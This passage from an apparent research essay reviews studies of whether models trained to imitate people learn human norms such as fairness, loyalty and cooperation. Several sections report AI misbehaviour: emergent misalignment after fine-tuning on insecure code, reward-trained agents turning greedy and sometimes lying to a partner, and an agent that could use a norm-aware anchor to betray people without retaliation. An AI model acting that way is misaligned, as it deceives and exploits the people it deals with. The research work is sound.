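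The second step depends on how varied the records are. Suppose it takes 20 bits to describe a surface pattern, such as that an army in Venice seldom enters Trieste in spring, and 200 bits to describe the norm of sparing an ally's undefended center, including how to recognize an ally. If the records show this restraint at only five centers, five surface patterns take 100 bits, fewer than the norm, but if they show it at all 34 centers, the patterns take 680 bits, more than the norm. A neural network's limited size similarly favors one general rule over many special ones, although the network doesn't count bits.

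A compact predictor would also have to represent what leads people to break their norms, such as a large temptation or a convenient excuse. It would then reproduce people's lapses as well as their restraint in new situations.

### Causal confusion

The network may instead rely on cues that merely accompany the real reasons for people's choices. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot that learns to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the bowl and reach beside it. It would then grasp the cup every time in training but fail when someone moves the bowl.

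Researchers call this causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) describes it as a fundamental problem. *GABRIL* (2025) still treats it as common and proposes using records of where people looked to reduce it. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because even a million demonstrations with the bowl beside the cup would fit both explanations equally well.

An imitator that sees the history of a game can also learn to repeat its own previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Suppose someone playing Italy treats Austria the same way as on the previous turn 98 percent of the time. A network that always predicts repetition is right that often, but it misses every turn on which an alliance forms or breaks.

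The 2019 paper proposed a remedy in which an imitator learns policies for many possible sets of causes, then intervenes in the environment to find out which set is right. The researchers tested it only in fairly simple artificial settings. The redrawn Diplomacy map would be such an intervention for a norm.

### Predicting people in new situations

Some evidence suggests that networks learn more than surface cues from prediction. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 pairs of language models. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and a version of it trained further to give answers people approve of. The models predicted 10,050 decisions people had made in bargaining, persuasion, price negotiation and two repeated games.

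The base model's predictions matched people's choices better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. Choices in long games depend heavily on reciprocity and retaliation, so predicting human text seems to teach a network something about both. The advantage held across ten ways of presenting the task, though the researchers could not score the base models in some simpler formats because the models assigned too little probability to the permitted answers. The comparison shows only which model predicts better, and a model could do so by using better surface cues.

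The further-trained models did better in one-shot games, by about four to one, and in the first round of the longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the extra training moves a model's predictions toward what people endorse or theory recommends, and away from what people do once they have a history together. A designer who wants to use a language model as an anchor would therefore have to choose between one that better predicts how people behave, including their bluffing and revenge, and one that is closer to the standards they profess.

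In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) tested small networks in situations beyond their training. In each of 144 simulated situations, an agent could complete a task or follow a rule of conduct. A formula standing in for human judgment never rewarded completing the task when breaking the rule was serious enough. Some networks learned to predict which action the formula would reward, and others learned by reinforcement to repeat actions that had earned a reward.

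The researchers then made the task twice as valuable as anything in training, in situations where completing it was always wrong. The predictive networks chose the task 8 or 9 percent of the time, depending on whether they had kept training on old examples. The reinforcement-trained networks chose it 69 or 83 percent of the time. This suggests that networks trained by prediction are more likely to keep following a prohibition when the stakes rise. But when the researchers gave a predictive network an extra input that marked where the prohibition applied, it chose the prohibited task 43 percent of the time, up from 8 percent.

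Varied training also seems to matter for predicting people. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) fine-tuned language models on simulated people whose beliefs changed according to simple formulas. Models trained on several formulas nearly always outperformed the originals in 150 games with settings outside the training range. The researchers concluded that the training had to cover different kinds of formulas.

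### Centaur and its critics

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Binz and colleagues introduced Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on people's choices in psychology experiments. They reported that it could still predict people's choices when an experiment's story or structure changed. Compact prediction requires this kind of generalization.

Much of the dispute concerns how Centaur makes its predictions. In the two-step task, a player's first choice usually leads to a particular second choice, which may earn a reward. Some people plan using these likely consequences, others mostly repeat whatever last earned a reward, and many do some of both. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur reproduces this spread of strategies, although it has no explicit mechanism for planning. Its average prediction error of 0.51 nats corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability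 of about 60 percent, while guessing between two options would give it 50 percent.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to becoming a model of behavior without cognition, and that it would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) disputes that Centaur is a general model of human behavior. The critics are right that accurate prediction does not establish how a network works. But the lack of an explicit mechanism doesn't show that Centaur relies on surface cues, because a network can learn a procedure that nobody built into it. The two-step task has no partner to treat fairly or unfairly, so success in it provides little evidence about norms.

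### Fairness and trust games

Language models often act as if they had learned a norm of fairness. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarizes ultimatum-game studies in which models reject low offers, as people do, unless researchers tell them to maximize only their own payoff. This exception is weak evidence that the models lack such a norm, because a model that follows instructions will play a selfish role when asked, whether or not it has learned the norm.

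Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, wrote 40 versions of each of seven decision problems, changing the story but not the choices or payoffs. For each of four language models, they used some of the versions to fit a formula that predicts the model's choices from the payoffs. They then applied the formula to a version they had left out and compared its predictions with those of a formula fitted directly to that version. They measured the difference by total variation distance, which ranges from zero, if the first formula carries over perfectly, to one.

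| Decision problem | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Choosing between lotteries | 0.052 |
| Guessing what others will guess | about 0.20 |
| Two-player games with a payoff table | about 0.20 |
| Public goods | 0.464 |
| Ultimatum | 0.480 |
| Dictator | 0.525 |
| Trust | 0.525 |

A small but consistent shift in the predicted amounts can produce a large distance, so a distance of 0.525 doesn't mean that half the choices changed. The contrast with lotteries is still striking. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the average distance by about 13 percent overall but increased it by 21 percent in the ultimatum game. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, was more consistent, but Dong and colleagues tested it only on the first three problems in the table.

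These results fit the surface-cue hypothesis, but the test is too strict for norms because it counts any effect of the story as a failure. A norm of equal division might reasonably apply between colleagues but not between rivals, and some of the stories would probably affect people too. The four models were small or old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

The stakes in such tests are usually low. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) had models divide sums of $5 to $15 in the dictator game, whereas the stakes in some human experiments vary a hundredfold. Making the models "sad" increased giving in those that reason before answering, but had less consistent effects in the others.

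*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) varied how much players lost by cooperating. It took seven families of language models and compared the base model in each with a version fine-tuned on example answers and one optimized further. Copies of each model played together for 200 rounds. In the public-goods game, players' return on each unit they contributed fell from 0.8 to 0.4 across versions of the game, so they lost more by contributing. The base models' contribution rate fell only from 60 to 57 percent, while the most heavily trained models' rate fell from 42 to 31 percent.

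In a game where players could pay to benefit others, the base models cooperated 53 to 54 percent of the time at every level of benefit. That is close to chance, so the steady rate may reflect insensitivity to the payoffs rather than a stronger commitment to cooperation. As in the fruit-picking experiment, researchers would need a comparison with neutral choices to tell a norm from indifference.

Letting the models see 40 past rounds instead of two reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the base models, 8 in the fine-tuned ones and 11 in the most heavily trained. Most of the growth in this effect had appeared by the fine-tuning stage, which trains models to imitate helpful answers, so that kind of imitation doesn't necessarily make a model a better partner. When Liu and colleagues gave models identical past records, the models' choices also depended on whether the instructions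 described a final round or possible further rounds, as we would expect if the models were complying strategically.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that how much models cooperate differs across providers and generations. Since these models are trained on broadly similar text, human text alone probably doesn't settle their norms. Prompts can also change a model's standards. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), added instructions drastically changed which acts Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged worthy of a good reputation, but had little effect on Qwen 2.5 7B.

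### Narrow examples with broad effects

Emergent misalignment is better evidence that imitation can instill a disposition. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it then behaved badly on unrelated questions. A model that had learned only a surface pattern would have written insecure code and otherwise stayed the same.

Later work gives some support to the idea that general harmfulness may be simpler for a network to learn than one harmful habit. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) cites studies that found features resembling a misaligned persona inside the networks, and one arguing that broad misalignment is easier to induce than misalignment limited to one task. The same mechanism could spread a good disposition from a few examples. But the paper warns against explaining the effect by treating models as people, and focuses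 instead on how similar the training data is to what the model already represents.

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates change substantially when researchers score the same answers with a different judge or threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability.

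What a network learns from a few examples seems to depend on what it has already learned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could use a model's internal activity on a set of questions before narrow training to predict how aligned its answers to them would be afterward (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*). The driving anchors learned only from driving records, and the no-press Diplomacy anchors learned only from game orders. Neither had earlier training on human language, so evidence from language models is a weak reason to expect them to learn general norms.

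### From the anchor to the agent

Even if the anchor represents a norm, an agent held near it doesn't necessarily adopt that norm. Whatever the anchor represents about loyalty or legitimate expectations reaches the agent only as probabilities, which a large enough reward can outweigh.

Suppose two anchors face an announced last turn for the first time. One has learned the norm and gives a stab a 2 percent probability, as people would. The other relies on a cue that is missing on this turn and gives the stab 40 percent. The stab is again worth 0.043.

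| Anchor | Stab rate at λ = 10⁻¹ | At λ = 10⁻² | At λ = 10⁻³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the norm | 3% | 60% | almost always |
| Relies on the cue | 51% | 98% | almost always |

Whether the anchor has learned the norm matters a lot when the anchoring coefficient is high and hardly at all when it is low. An agent could even use what an anchor has learned about a norm against the people who hold it. If the anchor accurately predicts when people retaliate, a reward-maximizing agent can work out when it can betray them without retaliation.

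Anchored language models have an advantage because the agent usually begins as a copy of its anchor, with everything the anchor has learned. It may lose some of this when it is trained for reward. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained models from several families to maximize their own rewards in three games where individual and joint gain conflict. Some of the models cooperated at first, but all of them were greedy by the end of training.

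In one game, two players exchange messages and then divide coins that are worth ten times as much to one of them as to the other. They earn the most together if they honestly report who values the coins more and let that player take them all. The trained agents told the truth about how much they valued the coins, but then both demanded every coin. They probably stayed honest because honesty made no difference to their rewards. An agent trained against a fixed GPT-OSS-120B, which could be misled, sometimes lied about which player valued the coins more.

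The listed penalty for departing from the starting model had a weight of only 0.001 in two games and zero in the third, so the experiments don't show whether a stronger anchor would have preserved cooperation. But the anchor clearly did not decide the outcome. Piche and colleagues also trained agents with an extra term that takes the partner's gains into account. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1, agents averaged 2.96 with this term and 1.0 without it.

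The more cooperative agents had learned to reward cooperation and punish greed, but they were still strategic and took more when their partner never punished them. In a game of dividing items with a partner programmed always to cooperate, they earned 134 points and the partner earned 103.

Brennan and colleagues measured how long learned behavior lasts once training rewards only the task. In their simplest model, an agent counts how often each action has been right in a situation. After 1,000 examples in which following the rule was right, the agent needs 1,000 examples that reward only the task before it breaks the rule half the time. But after 37 of those examples, it is more likely than not to have broken the rule at least once.

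Their small networks trained on about 139 human-judged examples of each situation, then on task-only examples. A predictive network that kept training on its whole history broke the rule 12 percent of the time after 21 task-only examples per situation. Networks that updated only on the newest example broke it more than 97 percent of the time after three or four. This suggests that designers could protect a norm by continuing to train on human records, as well as by penalizing departures from a frozen model. The networks had no KL penalty, though. Brennan and colleagues have proposed a test on language models that includes one, but they have not yet run it.

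A trained disposition can also stay fairly intact after further training on one subject but weaken a good deal after training on another. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained a small language model on texts meant to instill compassion for animals, then trained it further on either coding or helpfulness. When the further training used reinforcement learning, the model scored 30.3 percent on a test of that compassion after coding and 15.4 percent after helpfulness. When it used imitation of examples, the scores were 65.2 percent after coding and 35.7 percent after helpfulness.

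### Aiming at the norm directly

Designers could instead try to build the norm into the agent's reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from people's actions and infers a reward that would explain them. The agent then pursues that reward in new situations, where an imitator would need examples. In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), people played a cooking game in which they could give onions to another player. Latino participants gave more on average than White participants, and the rewards inferred for each group reflected this. Agents with these rewards carried the difference into versions of the game they had not seen, so the method has passed a modest test in new surroundings.

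Many different preferences can explain the same actions. Italy may spare Trieste because it values loyalty and plans well, or because it wants only centers and overestimates Austria's revenge. It may even want to lose but plan badly. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to identify the right preferences. Causal confusion can also affect learned rewards. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes robot-learning experiments in which rewards learned from people's comparisons picked up the wrong causes, even with large numbers of comparisons.

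*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the ambiguity by letting the person teach the robot. Both share the person's reward, but only the person knows it, which gives the person a reason to choose informative actions and the robot a reason to seek information. Diplomacy records contain few actions meant to teach, because the players were trying to win.

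Designers can write a dislike of inequality directly into an agent's reward, as in the Fehr–Schmidt model. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) gave agents this dislike in games where a group has to maintain a shared resource. Agents that disliked being ahead kept cooperating without anyone punishing them, provided there were enough of them in the group. They therefore passed part of the test in which retaliation is impossible. The fruit-picking agents had the same dislike and passed part of the cost test, because they helped more when the dislike was stronger. Agents that disliked being behind could sustain cooperation even in small numbers, because they punished defectors. But they punished because they had fallen behind, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Designers also have to know the norm in advance and be able to write it as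 a formula.

Sanctions reveal what people object to, which a record of ordinary actions leaves out. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that see every punishment in their group and learn to classify behavior as approved or disapproved. Groups of these agents developed norms, and the agents punished in line with their group, as the sanctioning test requires. But the researchers had built in the motivation to punish, so passing the test shows only that the agents learned what the group disapproves of, not that they came to care about it. Such agents would also enforce a harmful norm if their group did.

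Language models have so far made little use of evidence about how others behave and what they punish. In *NormGym* (2026), a set of simulated social settings, fine-tuning raised the rate at which a model both completed its task and followed the norms from zero to 13.7 percent. The norms in this test were new but of the same kind as those in training. The fine-tuned models still barely revised their beliefs about a norm after seeing how others behaved and what they punished.
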